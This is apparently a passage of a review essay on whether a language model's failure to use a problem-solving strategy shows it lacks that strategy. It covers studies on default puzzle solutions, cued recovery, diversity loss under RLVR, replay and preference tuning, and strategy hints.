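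If the model succeeds with both methods, comparing its accuracy with each shows whether its default is sensible. A model that gets 98% of counts right by cases and 80% by bijection has good reason to use cases. If the two percentages are equal, something other than accuracy must explain the default.

### Puzzles with every solution known

Hou and Tang compared free answers with directed ones on puzzles small enough for a program to list every solution. In their main task, five items each go in a different one of five places, and a list of exclusions leaves exactly two, four or six valid arrangements. A smaller puzzle of the same kind has three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, who each need one of three rooms, and the only restriction is that Cal can't have room 3. Four arrangements work:

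| Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | Room 3 | Room 2 |
| Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 1 |
| Room 3 | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| Room 3 | Room 2 | Room 1 |

Hou and Tang first told each model that any valid arrangement was acceptable and analysed 32 samples per puzzle. They then added facts that ruled out all but one arrangement. In the room puzzle, the fact "Ben has room 2" leaves only the last row. They did this for every arrangement of every puzzle to measure what they call cued recoverability, which is whether a model can produce a particular solution once a cue points to it.

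When left to choose, the models usually gave the same answer. On puzzles with six solutions, the most common one made up 58–72% of a model's valid answers. If all six had been equally likely, the most common answer in 32 samples would have made up about 26%.

Other solutions were rare. Hou and Tang ranked the six solutions by the order in which a simple search through the items by name would reach them, and the last appeared in only 4–10% of free answers, depending on the model. Yet when a cue pointed to a solution, the models produced it 95–100% of the time on average, whatever its rank. A solution that appears in 4% of answers has about a 27% chance of never appearing in 32 samples, so an evaluator could easily have listed it as missing.

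The pattern also held on ZebraLogic, a set of written puzzles about who lives in which house. Hou and Tang removed clues until several solutions fitted. Cued success was lower there, at 77–100%, but about the same for the default solution as for the others, so the models had no special trouble with the solutions they rarely gave.

In one experiment, the researchers left an earlier answer in the conversation and posed the same puzzle again. Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, repeated that answer more often. The increase was 15 percentage points when the answer was the model's most probable one and 33 points when it was less common. Cues towards the other solutions worked as well as before. A long conversation can therefore make a model's range of answers look narrower without making the alternatives harder to elicit with cues.

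Different models also tended to settle on the same solution. Any two of the three main models, which came from different developers, shared a default on 63–81% of the main puzzles, compared with about 30% if one of them had chosen evenly. This matters for the 42 strategies that none of Yang and colleagues' four models used. If models share defaults, a strategy's absence from the second, third and fourth models adds much less evidence that models don't know it than its absence from the first.

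### Why one solution becomes the default

Hou and Tang propose that the models behave as if they search in a fixed order and report the first solution they reach. A solver of this kind might assign rooms one person at a time, try the rooms in the order the puzzle lists them, back up when somebody has no room left, and stop at the first complete arrangement.

If the solver places people in alphabetical order, it puts Ann in room 1 and Ben in room 2, which leaves only the forbidden room 3 for Cal. It then backs up, moves Ben to room 3 and puts Cal in room 2, which gives the first row of the table. If the solver starts with whoever has the fewest options, it puts Cal in room 1, Ann in room 2 and Ben in room 3, which gives the second row. Programs for solving such puzzles have long used a version of this second rule because it finds dead ends sooner, so less work is wasted on them.

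The researchers formed this hypothesis on one set of puzzles and tested it on new ones, fixing every prediction before they sampled any answers. The two rules led to different solutions on about 150 versions of the puzzles. On those versions, 42–48% of the three main models' answers matched the fewest-options rule and 11–16% matched name order. The fewest-options rule therefore misses about half of the answers. The data also can't rule out that the models may start with the item they have read most about, because the item with the fewest options is always the one that the list of exclusions mentions most often.

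Reordering the places gives stronger evidence. If the room puzzle lists the rooms as 3, 2, 1, the fewest-options solver puts Cal in room 2, Ann in room 3 and Ben in room 1, and the third row becomes the default. When Hou and Tang reversed the order of the places in their own puzzles, the share of answers matching the newly predicted solution rose by 42–49 percentage points.

The word "prefer" can therefore be misleading, because a solver that stops at the first arrangement it finds never compares it with the others. Stopping early would also explain why the spread of answers hardly changed when Hou and Tang asked the models to choose one of the valid solutions at random. Shuffling the order of the puzzle's facts and relabelling the places for each sample increased the spread much more. On the six-solution puzzles, the answers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, had been about as varied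 as if it used 2.5 solutions equally often, and shuffling raised that number to 4.6. An evaluator who asks for a different solution and gets the default again has therefore learned little about whether the model has an alternative.

The default also doesn't depend on preference tuning. Hou and Tang also tested a smaller Olmo model before its preference tuning and reinforcement learning. At that stage, the model already gave its default in 64% of valid answers, and it produced 99.9% of the solutions that cues pointed to.

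### From different answers to different methods

Hou and Tang caution that a cue also simplifies the puzzle. Once Ben has room 2, only two people remain and one of them can't have room 3, so there is nothing left to search. Success shows that the model can reach that arrangement with the extra fact, but not that it considered the arrangement when it solved the original puzzle.

A bigger obstacle to applying the result to strategies is that, as with the eight queens, the arrangements are different answers, not different methods. The same search can reach all four rows of the room puzzle. A model that can solve such puzzles when they have one solution should therefore succeed with almost any cue, so near-perfect recoverability shows little more than that the model can solve the puzzles. But a model that is good at counting by cases has no procedure that would lead it to a bijection if someone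 added one more fact about the cubes.

One lesson that carries over is that something rare in a model's free answers isn't necessarily hard for the model to produce. But the 95–100% success rate shouldn't be used to estimate how many of the strategies missing from a model's answers it actually has.

Another of Hou and Tang's experiments comes closer to testing methods, and to the no-choice trials. They gave the models a search order, specifying which items to place first and which places to try first, and told them to keep the first choice that led to a complete arrangement. They picked orders that led to a different solution from both of the rules above. The share of answers that matched the imposed order rose by 39–72 points, and when they drew a new random order for each sample, the models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. So the models could apparently follow a search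 order they didn't normally use, and their usual order wasn't noticeably more accurate. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the order from the final arrangement, which a model could have reached another way.

On ZebraLogic, the same instruction appeared to hurt performance much more than it did. The first program that Hou and Tang used to read the answers found far fewer valid ones when the prompt imposed a random order. For Qwen3-1.7B the drop was more than 60 points, which would have suggested that a small model does much worse when it can't use its own method. But the instruction had also changed how the models wrote their final grids, and the program couldn't read many of them. With a better program, the difference was less than 4 points for every model. Hou and Tang chose that program after looking at the answers, so they repeated the main comparisons with new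 samples and got similar results.

### Naming the other strategy

Jangra and Muresan tested models on full solution methods in programming. For each competition problem in their DivAlgo collection, they selected two correct human programs that solve it in different ways. A language model labelled every program with its paradigm (its general type of algorithm), techniques and data structures. Two examples of paradigms are greedy algorithms, which take whichever option looks best at each step, and dynamic programming, which solves smaller versions of the problem first and reuses the results.

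They then asked models for a program that followed one of the two human approaches. The prompt contained only labels, such as "greedy" for the paradigm, "prefix sum" for the technique and "vector" for the data structure. To find a model's default, they checked which of the two human paradigms appeared more often in programs that it wrote without any such instruction. The percentages show how often a model's programs matched each paradigm:

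| Paradigm | Without naming it | After naming it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's default | 91.5% | 93.8% |
| The other one | 15.4% | 34.7% |

Jangra and Muresan conclude that the strategies are "latent rather than absent", because naming the other paradigm more than doubled the share of programs that used it. If the models had completely lacked these paradigms, naming them shouldn't have been enough to make them appear in so many more programs.

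The same figures also suggest that, for many problems, the models may not have had a workable version of the other approach. They failed to use the other paradigm in about 65% of the programs where the prompt asked for it by name. When the prompt named the default, it appeared in nearly 94% of programs, which suggests that the models can follow this kind of instruction, but the evidence is weak because they would mostly have used the default anyway.

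An average share of 34.7% could mean that the models can use the other paradigm on about a third of the problems and never on the rest, in which case they lack it, for practical purposes, on two problems out of three. Or it could mean that they use it about a third of the time on every problem, in which case they have it everywhere but don't follow the instruction reliably. We would need the results for each problem to tell which reading is right.

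The starting share of 15.4% raises a similar difficulty. On average, the models already used the other paradigm in about one program in seven, so some of the increase may come from problems where a model was already switching between the two. Problems where the other paradigm had a share of zero before anyone named it are the ones that bear on a claim about strategies that never appear, and the average doesn't separate these from the rest.

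The labels also reveal much less than a description of the bijection would. A programmer who is told that a greedy solution exists still has to work out which greedy choice to make, so a model given only the label can fail even if it would succeed with a fuller outline.

### Forbidding the default

An evaluator can prompt for the missing strategy without naming it by forbidding the others. Lu and colleagues (2025) call this denial prompting. As Jangra and Muresan describe it, the evaluator asks for a program, identifies the techniques it uses, forbids some of them, and asks again, adding to the banned list each round.

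If a model asked to list the items in a binary tree wrote a recursive program, an evaluator would forbid recursion. If the model switched to an explicit stack, the evaluator would forbid that too and see whether the model used Morris traversal next. A correct Morris traversal at that point would be better evidence that the model has the strategy than one written after a request by name, because nobody had mentioned it. The bans still help the model a little, because each one rules out an alternative.

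The result depends heavily on what the evaluator bans. Lu and colleagues' labels include code elements, such as a while loop or a break statement, that a program can often avoid without changing its algorithm. A model forbidden to use a while loop may write an equivalent for loop. An evaluator can also mistakenly ban something the missing strategy needs. Both solutions to the cube problem use factorials, so forbidding factorials would block the bijection as well as the casework. Jangra and Muresan point out that Lu and colleagues used only very simple problems, on which a model may have few sensible alternatives.

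In their own experiments, Jangra and Muresan used a looser version. They showed the model its earlier programs and asked for one with a fundamentally different approach, for up to five rounds. They then checked how often ten of a model's programs included both of the human approaches. The results for Gemma-4-31b, a Google model and the strongest of the three that they tested in this way, were:

| How the two human programs differ | No special request | Both approaches named | Different approach requested | Ten other human programs |
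|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 28% | 47% | 61% | 70% |
| Technique | 22% | 41% | 38% | 59% |
| Data structure | 10% | 16% | 23% | 80% |

Jangra and Muresan included the named condition as an upper bound on what models could do with explicit guidance. But when the approaches differed in paradigm or data structure, models did better when asked for something different than when given the approaches' names. Performance in the named condition is therefore not a reliable upper bound. A model can fail to produce an approach that the prompt names, yet produce it when the prompt only rules out what the model has already done. The labels may have been too terse to be useful, or the model may do better when it can choose among the remaining approaches, but the experiment doesn't show which.

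The request had no effect on Phi-4, a weaker Microsoft model, on problems where the paradigms differed. Its solutions included both paradigms in 25% of cases with or without the request, and in 27% when the prompt named them. If Phi-4 could use the other paradigms and merely favoured its defaults, at least one of the two prompts should have made a clear difference. Phi-4 more plausibly lacked the ability on many of the problems. However, its programs also failed their tests more often, so some correct ideas may have gone uncounted because of coding mistakes.

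Even Gemma-4-31b fell far short of the human programs when the only difference was the data structure. This may be due more to the request than to the model. The same algorithm with a different data structure is hardly a fundamentally different approach, so a model that followed the instruction closely would have looked for a bigger change.

### A strategy that disappears on hard problems

A model's default can also change with the size of the problem. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and asked whether the rules could produce a given string. Suppose S can become A followed by B, A can become "x", and B can become "y". Starting from S, these rules produce "x y" but not "y x". The grammars in the study had up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and the strings were up to 50 symbols long.

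A sound way to solve these problems is to work out a full derivation of the string from the rules or show that none exists. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models could do this for small grammars and short strings. In one response, GPT-4.1 mini tried the possible ways to split a five-symbol string, applied the same rule three times in a row and found a correct derivation.

As the strings grew longer, the models stopped working through derivations and began to guess from features that don't prove the answer, such as the length of the string or whether its symbols appeared somewhere in the rules. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the responses into derivations and guesses, and the share of derivations peaked at short lengths and then fell quickly. GPT-5's labels agreed with human labels on 83% of 62 responses, so individual labels are uncertain, but random errors of that size wouldn't produce such a steep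 fall.

An evaluator who tested only long strings would see almost nothing but guesses and might conclude that the models didn't know how to derive a string. But the models derived short strings, so they did know how. This is an exception to the idea that not using a strategy is strong evidence that a model lacks it when the model's default fails and the other strategy would succeed. Guessing does fail here, since the three GPT-4.1 models scored only 54–63% overall on a task where a coin flip scores 50%. Yet the models mostly stop using derivation, a sound method, on the long strings where they need it most.

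It is less clear whether this is a preference. Petty and colleagues call it "quiet quitting" and argue that the models could succeed on harder strings if they applied better strategies. They found that the models' answers got longer up to a point and then shorter again. The models weren't running out of room, since even the longest answers used only about a tenth of the available space.

But the sound method takes far more steps as strings get longer. Standard procedures take a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so going from 5 symbols to 50 multiplies the work by 1,000. With 500 rules and 50 symbols, they take around 60 million steps, far more than a model could write out. On the largest problems, then, a model that attempted a derivation would fail, and guessing may be its only option. The argument that models prefer to guess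 is more convincing for strings just beyond the length at which they switch, where a model might still have room to write out a full derivation.

Token use by the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini also peaked early and then fell as strings got longer. Petty and colleagues infer that these models start guessing too, but they couldn't check this without access to the models' full reasoning. The drop would also fit models that start a derivation but abandon it sooner. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep deriving for longer.

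Petty and colleagues' prompt let the models use any reasoning strategy. They suggest that explicit guidance about the strategy might improve the results, which in effect proposes no-choice trials. An evaluator could find the string length at which a model begins to guess, then give it slightly longer strings and tell it to write out every step of a derivation. If accuracy rose well above the level of guessing, the model had not been using a strategy it could still carry out. If the model followed the instruction but made mistakes, its switch to guessing would look more like a limit on how long a derivation it can complete than a preference.

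## How does training make strategies disappear from a model's output?

RLVR can make a strategy rarer even if it rewards that strategy every time it appears. Suppose a model solves the cube problem by casework in 60% of its answers and by the bijection in 20%, and gets the other 20% wrong. In each training round, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. Training then raises or lowers the model's scores for each answer according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

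In a typical group of ten answers, the average reward is 0.8, and each correct answer earns 0.2 more than that, whichever method it uses. The group has six casework answers and only two bijections, so casework gets a total push of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and the bijection gets 0.4. These pushes change scores that the model exponentiates to get probabilities, so equal pushes would keep casework three times as common as the bijection. Because casework gets the bigger push, its lead grows, and it makes up a larger share of the correct answers in the next group.

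d'Aliberti and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this process, in which each solution has its own score and training follows the average push exactly. With the starting percentages above, their equations take the model through these stages:

| Casework | Bijection | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 17% | 8% |
| 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% |

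Accuracy rises from 80% to almost 100%. The bijection's use rate falls by a factor of 20, even though the checker never marked a bijection wrong. The later stages take much longer than the early ones because a correct answer scores barely above average when nearly all answers are correct. A real training run might stop long before the last row.

The decline is also hard to reverse, because a strategy gets no direct reinforcement from a group of samples in which it doesn't appear. If a model uses a bijection in 20% of its solutions, a group of 16 samples has a 97% chance of including at least one. If it uses one in 1% of its solutions, the chance is 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%.

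Real networks are more complicated than this because they use the same parameters for many strategies and problems. Practising bijections on other problems could keep that strategy available for the cubes, while practising casework could displace it.

### Measuring the narrowing

To see whether real models narrow in this way, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of five tasks in which a program checks whether an answer is correct and also which solution it is. Models colour graphs, play Countdown, solve equations by picking steps from a menu, choose ingredients that meet dietary limits, and write one-line Python functions that return a divisor of each of several numbers. The measure of diversity is

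1 − Σq²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. It gives the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers are different solutions. In the first row of the table above, casework makes up 75% of the correct answers and the bijection 25%, so the diversity is 1 − 0.5625 − 0.0625 = 0.375. In the last row it is about 0.02. Unlike a count of distinct solutions, this measure doesn't rise just because a model gets more answers right.

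d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with three versions of RLVR, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in the Python task in more than one way. After training with one of the versions, it did so for as few as 22. A model with 0.5 billion parameters lost about 99% of its diversity on average, and two larger ones lost between 51% and 65%. Sampling the smallest model at higher temperatures hardly helped. Its diversity stayed at about 0.02 or less on all four tasks where there were enough correct answers to measure it.

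These solutions aren't always strategies, though. To solve x/2 − 9 = −1, a model can add 9 to both sides and then double them, or double both sides and then add 18. ModeBench counts these as two solutions, but Yang and colleagues would probably call them one strategy with the algebra in a different order. In one Python problem, the function has to return a divisor of each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, other than 1 and the number itself. There are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 valid combinations, but a function that looks for the smallest divisor will always return 2, 2, 7 and 3. A model that always gives this combination may be missing very few ideas.

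That matters for the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol answered each problem 512 times. The ranges below cover three levels of difficulty, except for graph colouring, where the figures are for the easiest level:

| Task | Known solutions per problem | Found in 512 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Python divisors | 222–355 | 1.3–3.8 |
| Ingredients | 16–17 | 4.9–6.9 |
| Graph colouring | about 6 | 2.5 |
| Equations | at least 5 | 1.0–1.9 |

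The prompt was partly responsible for the narrow range of solutions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed the equation prompt's guidance about the order of operations, sets of eight correct answers to the harder equations contained nearly one more distinct solution on average. They tested only finished versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and six other commercial models, so these results can't show that training narrowed the range.

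Studies that label mathematical strategies have found smaller losses. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six versions of RLVR. A language model grouped the correct solutions by strategy, and people audited its work. The researchers then calculated the effective number of strategies, which is the number of equally common strategies that would give the same variety. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model kept 83.7% to 99.9% of that number, depending on the version of RLVR, and the larger model kept 85.9% to 96.2%. For Lee and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell by about 22%, which is between these losses and the larger ones described earlier.

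The percentages from Yu and colleagues may understate the loss. The effective number can't fall below one, so a model that started with an effective 1.2 strategies would still retain 83% after losing all its variety. But the loss may also have been smaller because their models trained on each of 8,000 problems once, while d'Aliberti and colleagues' models trained on 384 problems eight times, which gave an early lead more chances to grow. Yu and colleagues also ran each version only once. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

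### Keeping rare strategies in training

If strategies disappear because the model stops sampling them, storing them should help. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried this with a method they call replay, which saves one example of each distinct correct solution the model finds and trains on the saved examples equally often. The model would then train on a bijection it found once as often as on casework it found a hundred times.

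After training with replay, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a diversity of 0.376, compared with 0.004 after ordinary RLVR. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 44% to 75%. Running ordinary RLVR for 50% longer left diversity at 0.013. Both versions started from the same model and drew the same number of new samples, and neither received solutions from outside. So the narrow range of solutions after ordinary training doesn't show that the original model lacked the others.

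Hu and colleagues changed the reward instead. During training, a larger model sorts each group of eight answers by strategy, and each correct answer's credit is divided by the number of answers that share its strategy. If five correct answers use casework and one uses the bijection, the five together get the same credit as the one, so training no longer reinforces casework more just because it is common. A setting can weaken this effect by reducing the division.

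On the triangle problem from the AIME, the trained model found all five human strategies, including similar triangles and trigonometry, in 32 samples, while the original model found two. The comparison is with the model before this training, so it doesn't show that ordinary RLVR had removed the other three. It does suggest that the model was capable of finding them, because the judge only sorted the model's own answers and never showed it a solution.

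The evidence is weak, however. Coverage was the same before and after training on 16 of the 20 problems and rose on the other four. Even if training had no effect, four chance changes would all be increases one time in 16.

### When raters prefer the familiar

Preference tuning can narrow a model's answers in a different way, because raters can prefer one correct answer to another. Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that people have a typicality bias, a tendency to rate familiar-sounding text more highly even when it is no better. A pretrained model already gives familiar text a higher probability, and tuning on these ratings raises it further.

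A standard form of preference tuning maximises the ratings minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Suppose two answers are equally good and the only difference in their ratings comes from familiarity. If that part of the rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of an answer's earlier probability, then

new probability ∝ (earlier probability)^(1 + a/b)

where a is the strength of the taste for familiarity and b is the strength of the penalty. When a and b are equal, tuning squares the odds. A model that used casework in 80% of its correct answers and the bijection in 20%, or 4 to 1, would end up at 16 to 1, and the bijection's share would fall to 6%. If a were twice b, the share would be 1.5%.

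It is less clear how well this applies to mathematics, where raters may care more about whether a proof is easy to check. A bijection written in ordinary textbook language might sound as familiar as casework. d'Aliberti and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues (2024) on how preference tuning reduces the diversity of output, but that work isn't evidence about particular strategies. The Olmo model that Hou and Tang tested already had a strong default before its preference tuning.

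Zhang and colleagues' remedy is verbalized sampling, which prompts the model to write several answers in one response and give a probability for each. For the cube problem, an evaluator could ask for five solutions this way. If a bijection appears in the list, tuning has not removed that strategy. The stated probability is a poor estimate of how often the model uses a method, though, since the model can write "20%" next to one it almost never uses when asked for a single solution.

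### Does RLVR add strategies or only reweight them?

So far, training has only changed how often a model uses strategies it could already produce. Whether RLVR can also add new strategies affects how we interpret a missing one. If it can't, any strategy that the base model (the model before RLVR) lacked will still be missing afterwards.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RLVR mostly reweights solutions the base model can already produce. They rely on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k samples. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per sample of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, rises from 2% to 45%. But pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%, because the base model will almost certainly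 solve both problems within 256 samples each, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. Trained models did better when k was small, but base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

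Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school word problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base models also gave a reasonably high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers conclude that the trained models' abilities come from their base models and are limited by them.

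Pass@k is indirect evidence about strategies because it counts solved problems, whatever method was used. A base model that solves the cube problem by casework gets the same credit as a trained model that uses the bijection, and a model can lose the bijection without any fall in pass@k if casework still works. The probabilities of the written solutions are more relevant because they depend on the particular argument, not just the answer.

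Later results also show that the loss at large k isn't universal. d'Aliberti and colleagues report that one version of RLVR lowered pass@32 from 87.5% to 76.7% on a set of AMC problems, while another, which gives more weight to successes when they are rare, lowered it only to 85.0%. The first version slightly raised pass@32 on Minerva. In Yu and colleagues' study, the smaller model's pass@64 started at 92.8% and ended between 85.6% and 93.6%, depending on the version.

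The strongest replies come from experiments that control what the model knows beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual functions, such as f and g, but never showed it the combination f(g(x)). RLVR then taught it to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested a similar claim with up to 512 samples per problem (k). The version trained with reinforcement learning kept its lead even at large k if the model had first learned the component skills separately, but the lead had almost vanished by k = 32 if the model had instead memorised the combined task.

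*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions in Countdown. It represents each expression as a tree. The tree for (28 − 4) × (3 + 2) has two short branches of equal length, while an expression that nests one operation inside another has a single long branch. After reinforcement learning, models succeeded with tree shapes that were absent from their training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided shapes. A new tree shape is closer to a new strategy than a higher score is, although it combines only familiar operations.

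In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised one model's accuracy on polygon rotation problems by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where the model needed a different kind of strategy from the one it had practised. In a matrix task, the base model did unusually well on such problems and training made it worse, so training can damage a useful approach as well as fail to create one.

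Qu argues that these results conflict less than they seem to, because the base models started in different states. Qu asks whether a model can produce a complete solution within a realistic number of samples, and whether it can carry out the component steps when someone else puts them together. That gives three main situations:

- If the model can do both, RLVR makes the complete solution more common.
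- If it can carry out the steps but almost never produces a complete solution, it has to learn to combine them, which RLVR sometimes achieves.
- If it can't carry out the steps either, it probably needs to be taught them before RLVR can help.

Yue and colleagues' models were mostly in the first situation, and Yuan and colleagues' were in the second. Qu's own experiments, with three small models and artificial tasks, show how training can fail in the second. Some models carried out every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. Once a modest number of worked examples combining the steps had made complete solutions possible, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

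A model that can use factorials and match two sets one to one may therefore still never produce the bijection for the cube problem. It has the component mathematics but doesn't combine it into the strategy, and RLVR can't help with that until the model produces a complete attempt.

Lacking certain habits can limit a model's learning in general. Qu reports that Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied four such habits: checking work, backtracking after a dead end, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Models that initially lacked these habits improved less under the same reinforcement learning. Training them further on text rich in the habits substantially increased their later gains.

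In this case, the absence of a habit predicted that the model would gain little from RLVR, but it didn't prove that the model was incapable of the habit. A model that backtracks once in a thousand answers will also gain little from RLVR, just like one that can't backtrack. Examples could help either model, by making backtracking more common in the first or by teaching it to the second, so the improvement after examples doesn't show which kind of model this was.

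### Would training have rewarded the strategy?

Training reinforces a useful strategy only if the model uses it during training and gets more reward by using it. Unless both happened, an evaluator can't conclude that a heavily trained model lacks a strategy just because the strategy is missing from its output.

The first condition often fails for rare strategies. Suppose a model uses the bijection in 0.1% of its attempts at a certain problem. In a run like those of d'Aliberti and colleagues, with 16 samples in each of eight passes, it gets 128 attempts, and the chance that at least one uses the bijection is 12%. If the training set has ten problems suited to a bijection, the chance of at least one use rises to 72%, although one rewarded answer among 1,280 may change very little.

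Theoretical work supports this. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a result by Foster and colleagues (2025) that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives good answers enough probability. An exception is training that rewards partial progress. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes work by Sun and colleagues (2025) in which models trained with more fine-grained rewards learned to solve problems they had initially failed in every sample. For example, a checker that gave some credit for setting up the matching could reinforce the use of a bijection before the model had ever completed one.

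The cube problem doesn't meet the other condition, because casework gets the full reward. Even a strategy with a slightly higher average reward can become rarer relative to another. Suppose a model uses casework in 60% of its answers and gets 95% of them right, uses the bijection in 2% and gets 99% right, and writes nonsense in the remaining 38%. The average reward is 0.59. An attempt at the bijection scores 0.40 above average and an attempt at casework 0.36 above, but casework is 30 times as common, so training reinforces it about 27 times as strongly overall. Training will mostly replace the nonsense with casework. Once most answers use casework, the average reward will be close to casework's and the bijection's small advantage will begin to matter, but by then the model may hardly ever use it.

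The argument is much stronger when the default strategy fails. Suppose a model is trained on counting problems with so many cases that casework never gives the right answer, and it uses a bijection in 5% of its attempts and gets those right. A group of 16 samples then has a 56% chance of containing a bijection, and over eight passes at least one is almost certain to appear. Since the checker rewards only those attempts, bijections should quickly become common. If the model still never uses one after such training, it probably either used them in well under 5% of its attempts at the start or couldn't carry the method out.

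Even then, a model that very rarely uses a strategy at the start of training may still know it. To use the argument, an evaluator needs to know what problems the model trained on, how many samples it drew, and what the checker rewarded. Developers of commercial models seldom publish these details, so evaluators of those models usually have to guess them.

### Comparing a model before and after training

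When earlier versions of a model are available, there is no need to guess. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and an evaluator can give the same problems to a checkpoint from before RLVR and one from after it. For the bijection, the results could mean the following:

| Before RLVR | After RLVR | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Not seen | Training made it rarer, and the model may still be able to use it |
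| Not seen | Used | Training taught it, or made a very rare strategy more common |
| Not seen | Not seen | Training didn't bring it out, and the model may or may not have it |

In the top-row case, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the earlier version used the strategy and ordinary RLVR isn't designed to remove it. But the drop has to be larger than chance would produce. If the earlier version used a bijection in 5 of 100 correct solutions and the later one in none of 100, the difference suggests a real drop, because with an unchanged use rate all five uses would come from the earlier version only about 3% of the time. Among 20 strategies, though, one such gap could easily occur by chance.

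The evaluator also needs to compare similar numbers of correct solutions from the two versions. If the base model is right 10% of the time and the trained one 80%, 100 samples from each will give about 10 correct solutions from the base model and 80 from the trained one. Getting 80 from the base model would take about 800 samples. Base models are also awkward to prompt. Yue and colleagues found that without worked examples, their base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but they left examples out because these could have influenced the models' reasoning.

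An evaluator who has access to the models' probabilities can avoid some of the sampling. If the base model wrote a solution that uses a bijection, the evaluator can compute how probable that exact text is under each model. It may be less probable under the trained model only because training changed the model's style, so the evaluator should make the same comparison for a casework solution from the base model. If the bijection solution became a million times less probable and the casework solution only ten times less, training has probably moved the model away from the bijection itself.

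Comparing more than two checkpoints can show which stage of training made a strategy rare. If a strategy is common after pretraining, rare after preference tuning and just as rare after RLVR, it probably became rare because of the raters' preferences. If it was already rare after pretraining, later training may only have continued a pattern in the pretraining text.

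## If the model fails even when given the strategy, is it ignorant of it?

Suppose an evaluator tells a model to count the cube towers with a bijection, and it still gets the wrong answer. The model may not know what a bijection is. Or it may know the technique but not see what to match with what, or find the right matching and then miscalculate 9!/(2!3!4!). Hou and Tang didn't have to separate these possibilities, because the models they tested nearly always succeeded when given the cue.

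Each possibility needs its own task:

- To test whether the model knows that the strategy exists, ask it how a bijection helps with counting and have it give an example that doesn't involve cubes.
- To test whether it sees when the strategy applies, give it a dozen counting problems and ask which technique suits each one, without solving any. Some should resemble the cube problem but not suit the same bijection, such as the towers seven cubes high.
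- To test whether it can carry the strategy out, spell out the matching and ask for the number of towers. Changing the cubes to three of each colour, which gives 9!/(3!3!3!) = 1680, prevents the model from repeating a remembered 1260.

A model can pass the last task and fail the one before it, because the last task's prompt supplies the hard part. It can also fail only the first, just as a child might put the ninth cube on top of the tower without having heard of bijections. The bare instruction "use a bijection" tests all these abilities at once, so a failure doesn't show which one is missing.

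### Strategies as hints

In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. They used a language model to extract the main strategies from every solution, typically three to five, and a program to sort them into 30 types such as angle chasing, case analysis and bijection. These types are broader than the strategies Yang and colleagues counted, because two solutions can both use case analysis and still have quite different decisive ideas.

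People and models differed most in geometry. People more often added lines or points to the figure, chased angles or used symmetry, while models more often set up coordinates. One of the easier problems asks for the perimeter of a square inscribed in a circle of radius 1. One way to solve it is to draw the square's diagonal, which is also a diameter of the circle and so is 2 units long. Each side is then √2 and the perimeter is 4√2. A solver using coordinates can put the corners at (±a, ±a) and solve a² + a² = 1, which gives the same side, 2a = √2. In algebra and number theory, people's and models' strategies were much more alike.

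Liang and colleagues then gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one extracted strategy at a time as a hint and checked their final answers. They call a strategy's success rate its executability:

executability = P(correct answer | problem, strategy, model, prompting protocol)

The protocol includes the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the space allowed for the answer. A strategy's executability therefore depends on both the model and the protocol. For example, GPT-5's programs for matrix exponentiation failed with one prompt and passed with another.

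How often a strategy was used did not reliably predict whether it worked as a hint. Hints about similar triangles or prime factorisation worked better when they came from human solutions, even though models used these strategies less. Hints about case analysis or coordinates often worked better when they came from a model's solution. So models may be able to use a strategy when someone suggests it, even if they seldom produce it themselves.

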